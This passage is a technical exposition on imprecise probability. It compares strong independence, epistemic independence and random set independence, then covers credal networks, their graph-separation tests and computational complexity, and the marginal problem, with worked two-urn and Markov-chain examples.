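For a general quantity f(X, Y), we first calculate g(x) = L₂(f(x, Y)) for each value x, and then L₁(g(X)), where L₁ and L₂ are the lower expectations over K₁ and K₂. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, call this *marginal extension*. When K₁ and K₂ each contain a single distribution, it reduces to the law of total probability.

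Zaffalon and Miranda also describe how this differs from strong independence. Both models combine an extreme point of K₁ with extreme points of K₂, but strong independence requires the same extreme point of K₂ for every value of X, while irrelevance lets it vary with X. For example, a match is least likely when q is 0.3 after a red ball and 0.7 after a white one. Strong independence excludes this combination because q must be the same in both cases.

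This freedom doubles the number of extreme points from four to eight. Destercke's *Independence concepts in evidence theory* lists all eight for a similar pair of urns, with chances of red from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 0.7, where the urn with the wider range is irrelevant to the other. For these urns, the four additional points widen the interval for the probability of a match from 0.32–0.62 to 0.24–0.74. The list grows quickly with more colours. If urn 1 held ten colours and urn 2 still held two, each extreme point of K₁ would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The nested calculation doesn't need the list, because it handles each value of X separately.

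Reversing the judgement means taking the expectation over urn 1 first, for each colour drawn from urn 2. If the ball from urn 2 is red, the probability of a match is the probability of red from urn 1, which is between 0.5 and 0.8. If it is white, the probability of a match is the probability of white from urn 1, which is between 0.2 and 0.5. Let q be the probability of red from urn 2. The lower expectation is then the minimum of 0.5q + 0.2(1 − q), which is 0.29 at q = 0.3. The upper expectation is the maximum of 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.71 at q = 0.7.

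The difference of 0.01 at each end depends on the numbers and can be much larger. If the agent learns that urn 1 has exactly five red balls, the probability of a match still runs from 0.3 to 0.7 when urn 1 is irrelevant to urn 2. When urn 2 is irrelevant to urn 1, the probability is exactly 0.5, because a match has probability one half whichever colour comes from urn 2. A modeller who labels X and Y "irrelevant" without storing the direction can't recover which of these the agent believes.

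### A linear programme for epistemic independence

Judging irrelevance in both directions rules out some of the distributions that either judgement alone would allow. Write a, b, c and d for the probabilities of red–red, red–white, white–red and white–white, with the colour from urn 1 first. Epistemic independence restricts four conditional probabilities. For example, the chance of red from urn 2 after red from urn 1 is a/(a + b), which has to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying out the fractions makes every restriction linear:

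| Ball already known | Restriction on the other ball |
|---|---|
| Red from urn 1 | 3b ≤ 7a and 3a ≤ 7b |
| White from urn 1 | 3d ≤ 7c and 3c ≤ 7d |
| Red from urn 2 | c ≤ a and a ≤ 4c |
| White from urn 2 | d ≤ b and b ≤ 4d |

The upper probability of a match is the largest value of a + d that satisfies these restrictions, with all four probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The solution is the distribution (28, 12, 7, 12)/59, which gives a match probability of 40/59.

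No allowed distribution does better, and it takes only three of the restrictions to show it. Each bracket below is at most zero:

3(3a − 7b) + 10(a − 4c) + 19(d − b) = 19(a + d) − 40(b + c).

So 19(a + d) is at most 40(b + c). Since b + c = 1 − (a + d), this means a + d is at most 40/59. The range for q is symmetric around one half, so swapping the colour names in urn 2 leaves K₂ unchanged. The swap turns every match into a mismatch, so the probability of a mismatch is also at most 40/59. The lower probability of a match is therefore 1 − 40/59 = 19/59.

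The lower limit can also be interpreted in terms of bets. An agent that judges the urns epistemically independent accepts each bet below, because learning the colour of one ball does not change the agent's interval for the other. The first bet has an expected value of 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0 at q = 0.3, and a positive one at any higher q.

| Bet, and number of units | Red–red | Red–white | White–red | White–white |
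|---|---|---|---|---|
| If urn 1 gives red: win 7 on red from urn 2, lose 3 on white (3 units) | 21 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| If urn 2 gives white: win 4 on white from urn 1, lose 1 on red (10 units) | 0 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| If urn 2 gives red: win 1 on red from urn 1, lose 1 on white (19 units) | 19 | 0 | −19 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | −19 | −19 | 40 |

The total is the same as paying 19 for 59 tickets that each pay 1 if the balls match. So the agent is committed to paying 19/59 for one such ticket, although it never assessed that bet directly. In the general formula of de Cooman and colleagues, the lower expectation of any quantity is likewise the highest price that a combination of conditional bets on single variables can support. An agent that judges only urn 1 irrelevant to urn 2 can use the bets on urn 2 but not the conditional bets on urn 1, so the highest price it can reach for the ticket is 0.30.

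The independent natural extension is the intersection of the two irrelevant natural extensions, but its interval can be narrower than the overlap of their two nested intervals. Here the overlap is 0.30 to 0.70, which is safe but too wide. To reach 0.70 with urn 1 irrelevant to urn 2, a distribution needs q = 0.7 after red and 0.3 after white, and then no value of p keeps both conditional probabilities for urn 1 within its range.

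The extra work of solving the linear programme matters only for some decisions. De Cooman and colleagues use an example of Walley's with two binary variables, each of which has a probability between 2/5 and 1/2 of being 1. The probability that the variables are equal is at least 1/2 under strong independence and at least 5/11 under epistemic independence. An agent will therefore take an even-money bet that they are equal if it has judged them strongly independent, but not if it has judged them only epistemically independent.

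### What the painter may look at

Under random set independence, some balls are still bare when drawn, and the painter then chooses their colours. Both balls are already coloured and match with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.21. They are already coloured and differ with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is also 0.21. In the remaining 0.58 of cases at least one ball is bare, so the painter can make the two match or differ. The probability that they match therefore lies between 0.21 and 0.79. For a general quantity, the lower expectation is calculated by multiplying its smallest value within each pair of colour sets by the product of the two sets' masses, then summing over all pairs.

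The same story gives the narrower intervals if the painter has less freedom. *Independence concepts in evidence theory* (Couso, 2007) analyses mass functions and separates three conditions: the draws are independent, the colours given to two bare balls are independent, and the paint on one ball does not depend on which ball came from the other urn. Destercke adds the matching condition for irrelevance. For these urns, that condition lets the paint on the ball from urn 2 depend on the final colour of the ball from urn 1, while the paint on the ball from urn 1 follows a fixed rule.

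Under Destercke's condition, a painter who wants a match succeeds whenever the ball from urn 2 is bare, which has probability 0.4. The ball from urn 2 is already red with probability 0.3 and white with probability 0.3, so it matches the other ball by chance with probability 0.3p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3. The total probability of a match is 0.7, as in the nested calculation.

Couso's second condition does not by itself narrow the interval for a match. If a painter always makes two bare balls red, their colours are independent in the technical sense, since neither is random, but the balls still match. The third condition narrows it. In one of Couso's examples, a single throw of a die decides the colour of every bare ball, which is red on a five and white otherwise. The resulting distribution does not factorise, but it is a mixture of two products, with weight 1/6 on the urns with eight and seven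 red balls and 5/6 on those with five and three, so the strongly independent set contains it. Common randomness in the painting therefore does not enlarge the convex hull, but letting a painter look at the other ball does.

Without any restriction on the draw or the painting, only the marginals constrain the joint model. For given chances of red p and q, the probability of two reds can be anywhere from the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 to the smaller of p and q. A match then has probability between |p + q − 1| and 1 − |p − q|. Since both chances can be 0.5, the probability of a match can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Other marginals can give a narrower range. If both urns had a chance of red between 0.8 and 0.9, a match would have probability at least 0.6 however the draws were connected.

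### Fourteen events out of sixteen

The example uses matching because most events have the same bounds under every model. The probability of two reds, for instance, is between 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 under strong independence, epistemic independence, irrelevance in either direction and random set independence. Couso and colleagues state the general rule that for any event "A and B", with A about one urn and B about the other, the lower probability is the product of the two lower probabilities, and the upper probability is the product of the two upper ones.

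Strong independence, irrelevance, epistemic independence and random sets all give the same bounds on the probability of two reds. Under irrelevance, that probability is the probability of red from urn 1 times q, the probability of red from urn 2 after that red ball. Irrelevance differs from strong independence only in letting q change with the colour of the first ball, and this calculation uses only the value of q after red, so the two agree. A match can also be two whites, so it involves both values of q, and it is least likely when q is low after red and high after white. Epistemic independence lies between strong independence and irrelevance, so it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. With random sets, two reds are certain only if both balls are already red, and possible only if neither is already white, which gives the same two products as bounds.

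Agreement on "A and B" carries over to "A or B", because the complement of "A or B" is "not A and not B". Two balls, each one of two colours, give sixteen events, including the impossible and the certain one. The models agree on all of these except "the colours match" and "the colours differ". A modeller who compares the models only on whether two pumps both fail, or whether at least one does, will wrongly conclude that it makes no difference which definition of independence is used, because the models differ on questions such as whether two instruments agree with each other.

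Unknown interaction is easier to distinguish from strong independence, since its interval for two reds is 0 to 0.7. The linked urns are harder to distinguish because they give the same intervals as strong independence for two reds (0.15 to 0.56) and two whites (0.06 to 0.35). Only the mixed pairs differ. Red then white has probability 0.24 to 0.35 for the linked urns, compared with 0.15 to 0.56 under strong independence.

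The expected value of a sum depends even less on the choice of model than the probability of an "and" does. The expected number of red balls is p + q, whatever the connection between the draws, so it ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 in every model in the table. An agent that cares only about an expected total, such as the combined cost of two repairs, does not have to choose between these models. It does still need to know whether the unknown contents of the urns are linked. For example, if the unknown balls in the two urns had opposite colours, the expected number of reds would lie between 1.1 and 1.2.

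De Cooman and colleagues prove that the product rule extends from events to quantities under both strong and epistemic independence, as long as at least one of the two quantities is never negative. It can fail when both can be either positive or negative. If each ball scores +1 for red and −1 for white, the expected product of the two scores runs from −0.24 to 0.24 under strong independence, and from about −0.36 to 0.36 under epistemic independence. The product is +1 when the balls match and −1 otherwise, so these ranges restate the earlier difference in the probability of a match.

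### Finding mistakes in a joint model

The most natural mistake in the two-urn problem is adding the probability intervals for each pair of colours. Two reds have probability 0.15 to 0.56 and two whites 0.06 to 0.35, so adding them gives 0.21 to 0.91 for a match. The same method also gives 0.21 to 0.91 for a mismatch. These intervals cannot both be right, because the upper probability of an event and the lower probability of its complement must add up to 1. The upper bounds for two reds and two whites cannot be added because 0.56 requires eight red balls in urn 1 and 0.35 requires five.

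Every joint model should also reproduce the marginal intervals it was built from, which here are 0.5 to 0.8 for red from urn 1 and 0.3 to 0.7 for red from urn 2. This test is necessary, but a model can pass it even when its components are dependent. De Cooman and colleagues give the example of two binary variables, X and Y, that the agent knows to be equal, while knowing nothing about their common value. Each marginal interval is 0 to 1, as it would be if the variables were unrelated. The product rule fails, however, because the upper probability that X is 0 and Y is 1 is 0 instead of 1 × 1 = 1.

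Checking that a joint model satisfies the product rule does not show which model it is either. De Cooman and colleagues prove that if a joint model lies between two models that satisfy the rule, and has the same marginals as they do, it also satisfies the rule. For example, averaging the lower expectations from strong and epistemic independence gives a model with correct marginals and correct products, but its lower probability for a match is about 0.35, which follows from neither judgement of independence. This error can be detected only by checking an event that relates the two urns.

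For such events, the nesting of the sets is a useful check on the calculation. The interval under epistemic independence must contain the interval under strong independence and lie inside both nested intervals, and the interval under random set independence must contain all of these. A linear programme that returns 0.29 as the lower probability of a match is probably missing the restrictions for one direction, and one that returns 0.40 has a restriction that is too tight.

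Special cases with known answers are another way to test the calculation. De Cooman and colleagues show that strong and epistemic independence give the same joint model whenever one component is a single distribution or is completely unknown. If urn 2 has exactly five red balls, the probability of a match should be exactly 0.5 under both. If the contents of urn 1 are completely unknown, it should range from 0.3 to 0.7 under both.

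Some mistakes appear only when a component changes after the joint model is built. New information about one part can then break epistemic independence, as in Moral and Cano's argument for strong independence. Cozman shows that this happens when an agent edits one marginal but keeps the old conditional distributions. Suppose the agent learns that urn 2 has exactly five red balls and sets q to 0.5 in each extreme point. In the point (28, 12, 7, 12)/59, the chance of red from urn 1 is 0.8 after red from urn 2 and 0.5 after white, so the probability of a match in the edited point is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. In the edited model, this probability ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, although the correct answer is exactly 0.5. To get that answer, the agent has to replace K₂ and solve the linear programme again.

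## Joining many components in a network

Joining two components takes only one judgement of independence, but twenty variables form 190 pairs, and for many pairs the right judgement is conditional. For example, two symptoms of a disease tend to occur together in the general population but may be independent among patients known to have the disease. A *credal network* stores these judgements in a graph, with a component for each variable.

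The graph has one node per variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a *parent* of B. The *descendants* of B are the nodes that can be reached from B by following arrows. Each variable has a local credal set for every combination of its parents' values, and a *root*, which has no parents, has a single local set. Exactly one component describes each variable, so there are never conflicting descriptions of the same variable. The missing arrows express independence through the *Markov condition*, under which a variable is independent, given its parents, of all the other variables that are not its descendants.

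If every local set contains a single distribution, the network is a Bayesian network, and the only joint distribution that satisfies the Markov condition is the product of the local probabilities. With larger local sets, the joint model depends on which definition of independence the Markov condition uses.

The *strong extension* is the convex hull of the joint distributions obtained by choosing an extreme point from every local credal set, separately for each combination of parents' values, and multiplying them as in a Bayesian network with this graph. The *epistemic extension* is based on interpreting the Markov condition as epistemic irrelevance. It is the largest joint set in which, given a variable's parents, its other non-descendants are epistemically irrelevant to it. A joint distribution belongs to this set if the conditional distribution of each variable, given the values of all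 its non-descendants, lies in the local set for its parents' values. This conditional distribution may vary within the local set as the other non-descendants vary.

In *Credal Nets under Epistemic Irrelevance*, De Bock and de Cooman (2012) build the epistemic extension from bets. If an agent accepts a bet on a variable given its parents' values, it still accepts the bet when it also learns the values of any other non-descendants. The joint model contains exactly the bets that follow from these by scaling and adding.

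The strong extension always lies inside the epistemic one, so the epistemic interval for any quantity contains the strong interval.

### Two roots and a comparison

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) uses a network with three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C. A and B are roots, and each is "yes" with probability between 0.4 and 0.5, like the two variables in Walley's example. C has both as parents and is "yes" exactly when they agree.

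Under the strong extension, C is "yes" with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances for A and B. This is 0.5 if either chance is 0.5, and 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if both are 0.4. The interval is therefore 0.50 to 0.52.

For the epistemic extension, neither root is a descendant of the other, so each must be irrelevant to the other. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. A chance of "yes" between 0.4 and 0.5 means that the odds of "yes" to "no" are between 2/3 and 1. These limits have to hold for each root after either value of the other, which gives four restrictions:

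- a is between 2/3 and 1 times b, and also between 2/3 and 1 times c;
- d is between 1 and 3/2 times b, and also between 1 and 3/2 times c.

Averaging over b and c, a is between 1/3 and 1/2 of b + c, and d is between 1/2 and 3/4 of it. So a + d, the probability that the roots agree, is between 5/6 and 5/4 of b + c. Since a + d and b + c sum to 1, the probability of agreement is between 5/11 and 5/9, or about 0.455 to 0.556. The distributions (2, 3, 3, 3)/11 and (2, 2, 2, 3)/9 reach these limits. Cozman lists them as the only extreme points of the epistemic model of the roots besides the four products. They make the interval for C five times as wide.

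Suppose that C is an unreliable comparison, with a probability of "yes" between 0.9 and 1 if the roots agree and between 0 and 0.1 if they differ. Calculating the limits for C does not require a new linear programme. The lower probability of "yes" is 0.9 after agreement and 0 after disagreement, so overall it is 0.9 × 5/11, or about 0.41. The upper probability is 5/9 + 0.1 × 4/9 = 0.6. De Bock proves that this nested calculation, like the one for two urns, works in the epistemic extension of any network whose variables split into two groups, with every variable in the first group an ancestor of every variable in the second.

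### Reading independences off a graph

The Markov condition directly includes only some of the independences in a network. In the chain W → X → Y → Z, it makes Y independent of W given X, and Z independent of the pair (W, X) given Y. It does not directly include the independence of W and Z given X. For Bayesian networks, the *d-separation* test finds such further independences from the arrows alone. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A known variable blocks any path through it, unless two arrows of the path meet head to head there. In that case, the path is blocked if the variable and all its descendants are unknown. In the chain, knowing X blocks the only path from W to Z, so W and Z are independent given X.

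The standard proof that d-separation is reliable uses the *graphoid axioms*, a few rules for deriving one independence from others. In the table, X ⊥ Y | Z means "X is independent of Y given Z", except in the column for irrelevance, where it means "X is irrelevant to Y given Z". The table leaves out any Z that stays fixed throughout a rule.

| Axiom | Complete independence | Strong independence | Irrelevance | Epistemic independence |
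|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Symmetry:* X ⊥ Y implies Y ⊥ X | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Redundancy:* X ⊥ Y given X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Decomposition:* X ⊥ (Y, W) implies X ⊥ Y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Weak union:* X ⊥ (Y, W) implies X ⊥ Y given W | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Contraction:* X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ W given Y, imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Intersection:* X ⊥ Y given W, and X ⊥ W given Y, imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | If no probability is zero | No | No | No |

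Complete independence satisfies the rules because each member of the set is an ordinary distribution that satisfies them by itself. Irrelevance satisfies decomposition because, if learning X leaves the credal set for the pair (Y, W) unchanged, it also leaves the set for Y unchanged. It satisfies weak union because conditioning two identical sets on the same value of W gives identical results, so the set for Y given that value is unchanged too.

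Epistemic independence also needs decomposition in the reverse direction, meaning that if learning both Y and W changes nothing about X, then learning Y alone must change nothing about X either. If a member of the set gives some quantity about X its lowest expected value, that value is an average of the expected values after each possible observation of Y and W. By assumption, none of these can be lower, so they must all be equal to it. The expected value after learning Y alone is therefore the same.

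Contraction fails in a case with one switch and two coins. Each coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. The coins have the same chance if the switch is up and different chances if it is down. The tosses are independent. The agent knows nothing about the switch, so its probability interval for "up" is 0 to 1.

The agent's interval for heads on the first coin is 0.4 to 0.6, whatever the position of the switch. After the first toss, its interval for heads on the second coin is also 0.4 to 0.6 in either position. Its interval for the switch being up stays at 0 to 1 after the tosses. So the switch is epistemically independent of the first coin, and of the second coin given the first. The switch is not independent of the two coins together, as contraction would require, because the coins match with probability exactly 0.52 if the switch is up and exactly 0.48 if it is down.

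The two coins play the same role, so the example is also a counterexample to intersection. It works for strong independence too, if strong independence means that the joint set is the hull of all products.

The failure can occur without complete ignorance about the switch. Cozman gives an example with the chain W → X → Y → Z in which every probability is positive. The probability of Z is between 0.7 and 0.8 given Y, and between 0.1 and 0.2 given not-Y. A group of experts begins with the 64 products of local extreme points in which these two probabilities are either 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.8 and 0.1. All 64 give Z a probability of at least 0.38 given X. The experts then add one distribution in which the probability of Z varies with W but stays within the local intervals.

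The enlarged set still satisfies the Markov condition for epistemic independence. But the lower probability of Z is 8501/22707 (about 0.374) given X, and 0.38 given X and W. Applying d-separation to the graph would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that W is irrelevant to Z once X is known.

Strong extensions do not have this problem. Each extreme point is a Bayesian network on the same graph, so d-separated variables are independent in each. Cozman adds that these variables are also epistemically independent in the whole set.

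### A one-way test for irrelevance

De Bock questions whether contraction should count as an axiom. It assumes that beliefs about Y, together with beliefs about W given Y, determine all beliefs about the pair. The product rule makes this true for a single distribution. But a credal set can also contain links between unknown chances, such as the one controlled by the switch, and these can't be recovered from beliefs about the first coin and beliefs about the second given the first. De Bock therefore considers it a mistake to rank definitions of independence by the number of graphoid axioms they satisfy.

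The argument is a convincing defence of irrelevance, but a modeller still needs a way to read irrelevance from the graph. De Bock provides *AD-separation*, an asymmetric version of d-separation. It tests whether one variable is irrelevant to another by checking each path from the first to the second. A known variable partway along a path, where two arrows do not meet head to head, blocks the path only if the path leaves that variable in the direction of the arrow. In every network, AD-separation implies irrelevance in the epistemic extension. The proof does not use the graphoid axioms.

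In the chain, W is irrelevant to Z given X, because the path from W to Z leaves X along an arrow. The path from Z to W leaves X against an arrow, so the test does not establish that Z is irrelevant to W given X. If two symptoms have a common cause, the test establishes that each is irrelevant to the other given that cause, because both arrows point away from it.

The missing direction of irrelevance can affect inferences. Suppose that, in the chain from smoking to lung cancer to a test result, exactly 60 percent of people with lung cancer smoke and the test detects the disease with probability 0.8 to 0.9. In a Bayesian network, the test result would not change the probability that a patient known to have lung cancer smokes. In the epistemic extension, a positive result changes that probability from exactly 0.6 to an interval from 0.571 to 0.628, because the detection rate could be 0.8 for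 smokers and 0.9 for everyone else, or the reverse. If the modeller knows that the test responds only to the tumour, this interval is too wide, and the strong extension is the better model.

Cozman recovers d-separation by strengthening the Markov condition instead. Each variable must be epistemically independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, and must stay independent however the agent changes its beliefs about the non-descendants. Cozman proves that this holds exactly when the same variables are strongly independent given the parents, which leads to the strong extension. The condition resembles Moral and Cano's argument for strong independence and faces the same objection, which is that an agent that keeps the local sets can rebuild the joint model instead.

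### Parts with no arrows between them

A network without arrows joins any number of components that the agent judges independent. With three or more components, epistemic independence has two versions. The agent may judge that learning some of the variables would not change its beliefs about any single remaining variable, or about any group of them. The second judgement is stronger, and some joint sets satisfy only the first. But de Cooman and colleagues prove that the largest joint set, the independent natural extension, is the same for both, so a modeller who wants to use it does not have to choose between them.

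This joint set has three of the properties that make ordinary multiplication modular. Its marginal for any subset of the variables is the independent natural extension of that subset alone, so adding an unused component doesn't change any answer about the others. Joining is also associative, so joining A to B and then adding C gives the same model as joining A to the combination of B and C. If the credal set for one part shrinks, the joint set shrinks or stays the same. Strong independence also has all three properties.

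Both models also support a law of large numbers. Take n quantities, each with a range no longer than B, and average their lower expectations and their upper expectations. De Cooman and colleagues show that the average outcome falls between these two figures, give or take ε, with lower probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−nε²/4B²).

For 4,000 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a probability of "yes" between 0.4 and 0.5, the proportion of "yes" outcomes is between 0.3 and 0.6 with lower probability above 0.9999. Under unknown interaction this guarantee fails, because the variables could all be copies of one another, which would make the proportion either 0 or 1. So without some judgement of independence, adding more components does not make the average more predictable.

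### Calculating along a chain

A linear programme can find any lower expectation in the epistemic extension, but it needs an unknown for every combination of values, which means more than a million unknowns for twenty yes-or-no variables. Listing extreme points is often worse. Cozman's chain of four variables has seven local intervals, one for W and two for each of the others. Picking an end of each interval gives 2⁷ = 128 products for the strong extension. If each variable's chance may vary with everything earlier in the chain, as in the epistemic extension, there are fifteen choices instead of seven, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 extreme points.

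Cozman also considers the largest set that satisfies the Markov condition with epistemic independence, which requires irrelevance in both directions. That set has more than six million extreme points. The extra conditions remove distributions, but cutting pieces off a polytope can give it many more corners.

For many questions there is no need for either the full linear programme or the list. Consider a machine that is either working or broken each day. A working machine is working the next day with probability 0.8 to 0.9, and a broken one with probability 0.3 to 0.5. On Monday it is working with probability 0.6 to 0.7. To find the lower probability that it is working on Wednesday, start from the end of the chain:

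1. If the machine is working on Tuesday, the lower probability for Wednesday is 0.8. If it is broken on Tuesday, the lower probability is 0.3.
2. If it is working on Monday, the lower probability for Wednesday is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If it is broken on Monday, it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.
3. Overall, the lower probability is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60.

Each extra day adds two small calculations, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the chain. De Bock notes that the method works for both extensions when the question concerns only the last variable. The worst-case probability for each step depends only on the machine's current state, so the extra freedom in the epistemic extension doesn't change the answer.

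The epistemic and strong extensions do give different lower probabilities that the machine is in the same state on Monday and Wednesday. If the machine works on Monday, the worst case is the lowest chance of it working on Wednesday, and the lower probability of a match is 0.70 as before. If it is broken on Monday, the worst case is the highest chance of it working on Wednesday, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the lower probability of a match is 0.30. The overall lower probability in the epistemic extension is therefore 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54. This calculation uses different chances for the change from Tuesday to Wednesday depending on the machine's state on Monday. The strong extension does not allow that, and its lower probability is 0.584.

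### Why trees are easy under one reading and hard under the other

In a *tree*, each variable has at most one parent. In *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) give an exact algorithm for the epistemic extension of a tree. It updates beliefs about one variable after others are observed, by passing messages between neighbouring nodes, and takes time proportional to the number of nodes. They applied it to character recognition, with probabilities learned from data. Mauá and colleagues prove that the same task is NP-hard for the strong extension, even if no variable has more than three values, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

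The epistemic extension is more cautious than the strong extension but easier to compute. It lets the chance at a node differ depending on the values of other variables, so each case can be optimised separately. The strong extension requires the same value for each local chance in every case, so the best choice at one node can depend on the choices at all the others.

An example from Mauá and colleagues shows how much this freedom can change an answer. A hidden state is 0 on the first day with probability 3/4. It stays the same on the second day with probability 3/4, whichever value it has. A reading on the first day shows the true state with probability 3/4. Only the second day's reading has imprecise probabilities. It is 0 with probability between 1/4 and 1/2 if the second state is 0, and between 1/2 and 3/4 if the second state is 1. The agent sees that the second reading is 0 and wants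 the lower probability that the first reading was 0.

Before the agent looks at the second reading, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Second state 0 | Second state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading 0 | 7/16 | 3/16 |
| First reading 1 | 3/16 | 3/16 |

Under the strong extension, the worst chances of a second reading of 0 are 1/4 in the left column and 3/4 in the right column. Multiplying each entry by its chance gives a total of 4/16 for the top row and 3/16 for the bottom row, so the lower probability is 4/7, or about 0.57. Under the epistemic extension, the chances may also depend on the first reading. The worst chances are then 1/4 and 1/2 in the top row, and 1/2 and 3/4 in the bottom row, and the lower probability falls to 13/28, or about 0.46. An agent would therefore take an even-money bet that the first reading was 0 under the strong extension but refuse it under the epistemic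 extension.

The two extensions give the same bounds when the agent uses past readings to predict the latest hidden state, which is a common use of such models. Mauá and colleagues prove this for chains of hidden states of any length. The fast algorithm for trees therefore also gives exact answers for the strong extension in these cases.

For other questions about trees, the fast algorithm is still safe for a modeller who believes in strong independence, because its interval always contains the interval that strong independence gives. But the example shows that the algorithm's interval can be wide enough to change a decision, and the modeller then needs a slower method or an approximation.

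### Networks beyond trees

The epistemic extension loses its advantage in *polytrees*, where a variable may have several parents but at most one path still connects any two nodes. Mauá and colleagues summarise the results in a table much like this one.

| Network | Strong extension | Epistemic extension |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, predicting the latest one | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
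| Tree | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Polytree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General network | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Their proof for polytrees takes the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and encodes it as a network. It rescales the numbers to add up to 2 and gives each one a yes-or-no root about which the agent knows nothing. The root's value puts the number in the left or right group. A chain of three-state variables then collects the results. The chain starts in each state with probability 1/3. Each number v in the left group multiplies the probability of remaining in the first state by 2⁻ᵛ, and each number in the right group does the same for the second state. Any probability that leaves the first two states moves to the third.

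If the left group adds up to s, the chain ends in one of the first two states with probability (2⁻ˢ + 2ˢ⁻²)/3. The minimum is 1/3, reached at s = 1, when the groups have equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, the lower probability is exactly 1/3, because 1 + 2 = 3. The list 1, 1, 3 can't be divided equally, so its lower probability is higher, about 0.3365. A fast and sufficiently precise method for calculating lower probabilities in polytrees would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

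The proof applies to both extensions because all the imprecision is in roots about which the agent knows nothing. The worst case is then always a definite assignment of values to the roots, which corresponds to a product distribution. Mauá and colleagues show that in any network of this kind, the two extensions give the same bounds for a single variable below the roots if the agent has observed nothing.

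Inference in general networks is harder still. Mauá and colleagues show that it is NP^PP-hard even if all the network's variables are binary, because a credal network can encode a problem already known to be NP^PP-hard. That problem is to decide whether some of the variables in a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make the formula true.

These results concern the worst case, and some kinds of network are much easier. An older algorithm called 2U handles polytrees under the strong extension if all the variables are binary. The strong extension also has an approximation scheme that runs in polynomial time if the number of values per variable is limited and the graph is close enough to a tree. Mauá and colleagues knew of no counterpart to either result for the epistemic extension.

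For the epistemic extension, De Bock shows that one can often break a network that is not a tree into small pieces. One example is a model of ripening Camembert, in which the concentrations of yeast and lactose at each moment depend on both concentrations and the temperature at the moment before. Earlier work on this model used strong independence and had to estimate its bounds by random sampling. If the starting concentrations and the temperatures are known, the epistemic extension needs only a small linear programme, with two unconnected variables, for each combination of concentrations at each time step. The results are exact, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

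## Joining components that share variables

In a credal network, exactly one component describes each variable, but separately learned components often overlap. For example, one team may learn how rain affects a river while another learns how rain affects traffic. Each component includes a credal set for rain, and the two sets may differ. The *marginal problem* is to determine whether a joint model exists that has all the given components as its marginals. If the components share no variables, such a model always exists, because a product of the components is one. If they do share variables, a joint model may not exist even if every two components agree about their shared variables.

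### Three variables that cannot all differ

Three yes-or-no variables X, Y and Z could have one component for each pair, in which the two variables always differ and each of the two ways of differing has probability 1/2. The components agree wherever they overlap, because each gives both of its variables a probability of 1/2 of being "yes". But no joint distribution has all three components as marginals, since at least two of three yes-or-no variables must be equal.

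An agent that used these components separately could accept bets that guarantee a loss. It would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if X and Y differ, and the same for a similar ticket on each of the other two pairs. At most two of the three tickets can win, so it would pay $2.70 and get back no more than $2.

Comparing components two at a time doesn't reveal the conflict. If X, Y and Z are binary, and X always differs from Y in one component while Y always differs from Z in another, then X and Z must be equal. This contradicts the third component, but it follows only when the first two are combined.

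### The running intersection property

Such conflicts can arise only when the components form a loop. A list of components has the *running intersection property* if, for every component after the first, all the variables it shares with earlier components appear together in one of those earlier components. The chain (X, Y), (Y, Z), (Z, W) has this property. The pairs (X, Y), (Y, Z), (X, Z) do not have it in any order, because the last pair always shares both its variables with the earlier pairs, and neither earlier pair contains both.

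In *Compatibility, desirability, and the running intersection property*, Miranda and Zaffalon prove that if the running intersection property holds and every two components agree on their shared variables, then some joint model reproduces every component. They prove this for sets of acceptable gambles and then derive it for lower expectations, which covers credal sets. The number of calculations needed to check agreement grows only in proportion to the number of components. The property is also necessary for agreement to guarantee a joint model, because for any arrangement of variables without it, there are ordinary probabilities that agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution.

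For credal sets, a simple construction shows why the theorem holds on a chain. For any member P of the (X, Y) component, the (Y, Z) component has a member Q with the same distribution for Y, because the components agree about Y. Then P(x, y)Q(z | y) is a joint distribution with P and Q as its marginals. The same construction works from any member of the (Y, Z) component, so neither component loses a member. The (Z, W) component can be added in the same way, because the model built so far still has the original credal set for Z. With the three pairs, however, the last component overlaps the model built so far in both X and Z. No earlier component describes that pair, and the model already makes X and Z equal.

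*The marginal problem for sets of desirable gamble sets* (Dąbrowska, Van Camp and Quaeghebeur, 2025) extends the theorem to choice functions, which specify the acceptable options in every finite menu. The result requires a finite representation. It covers, for example, an agent that has a finite list of distributions and may choose any option that is best under at least one of them.

### Keeping every compatible joint distribution

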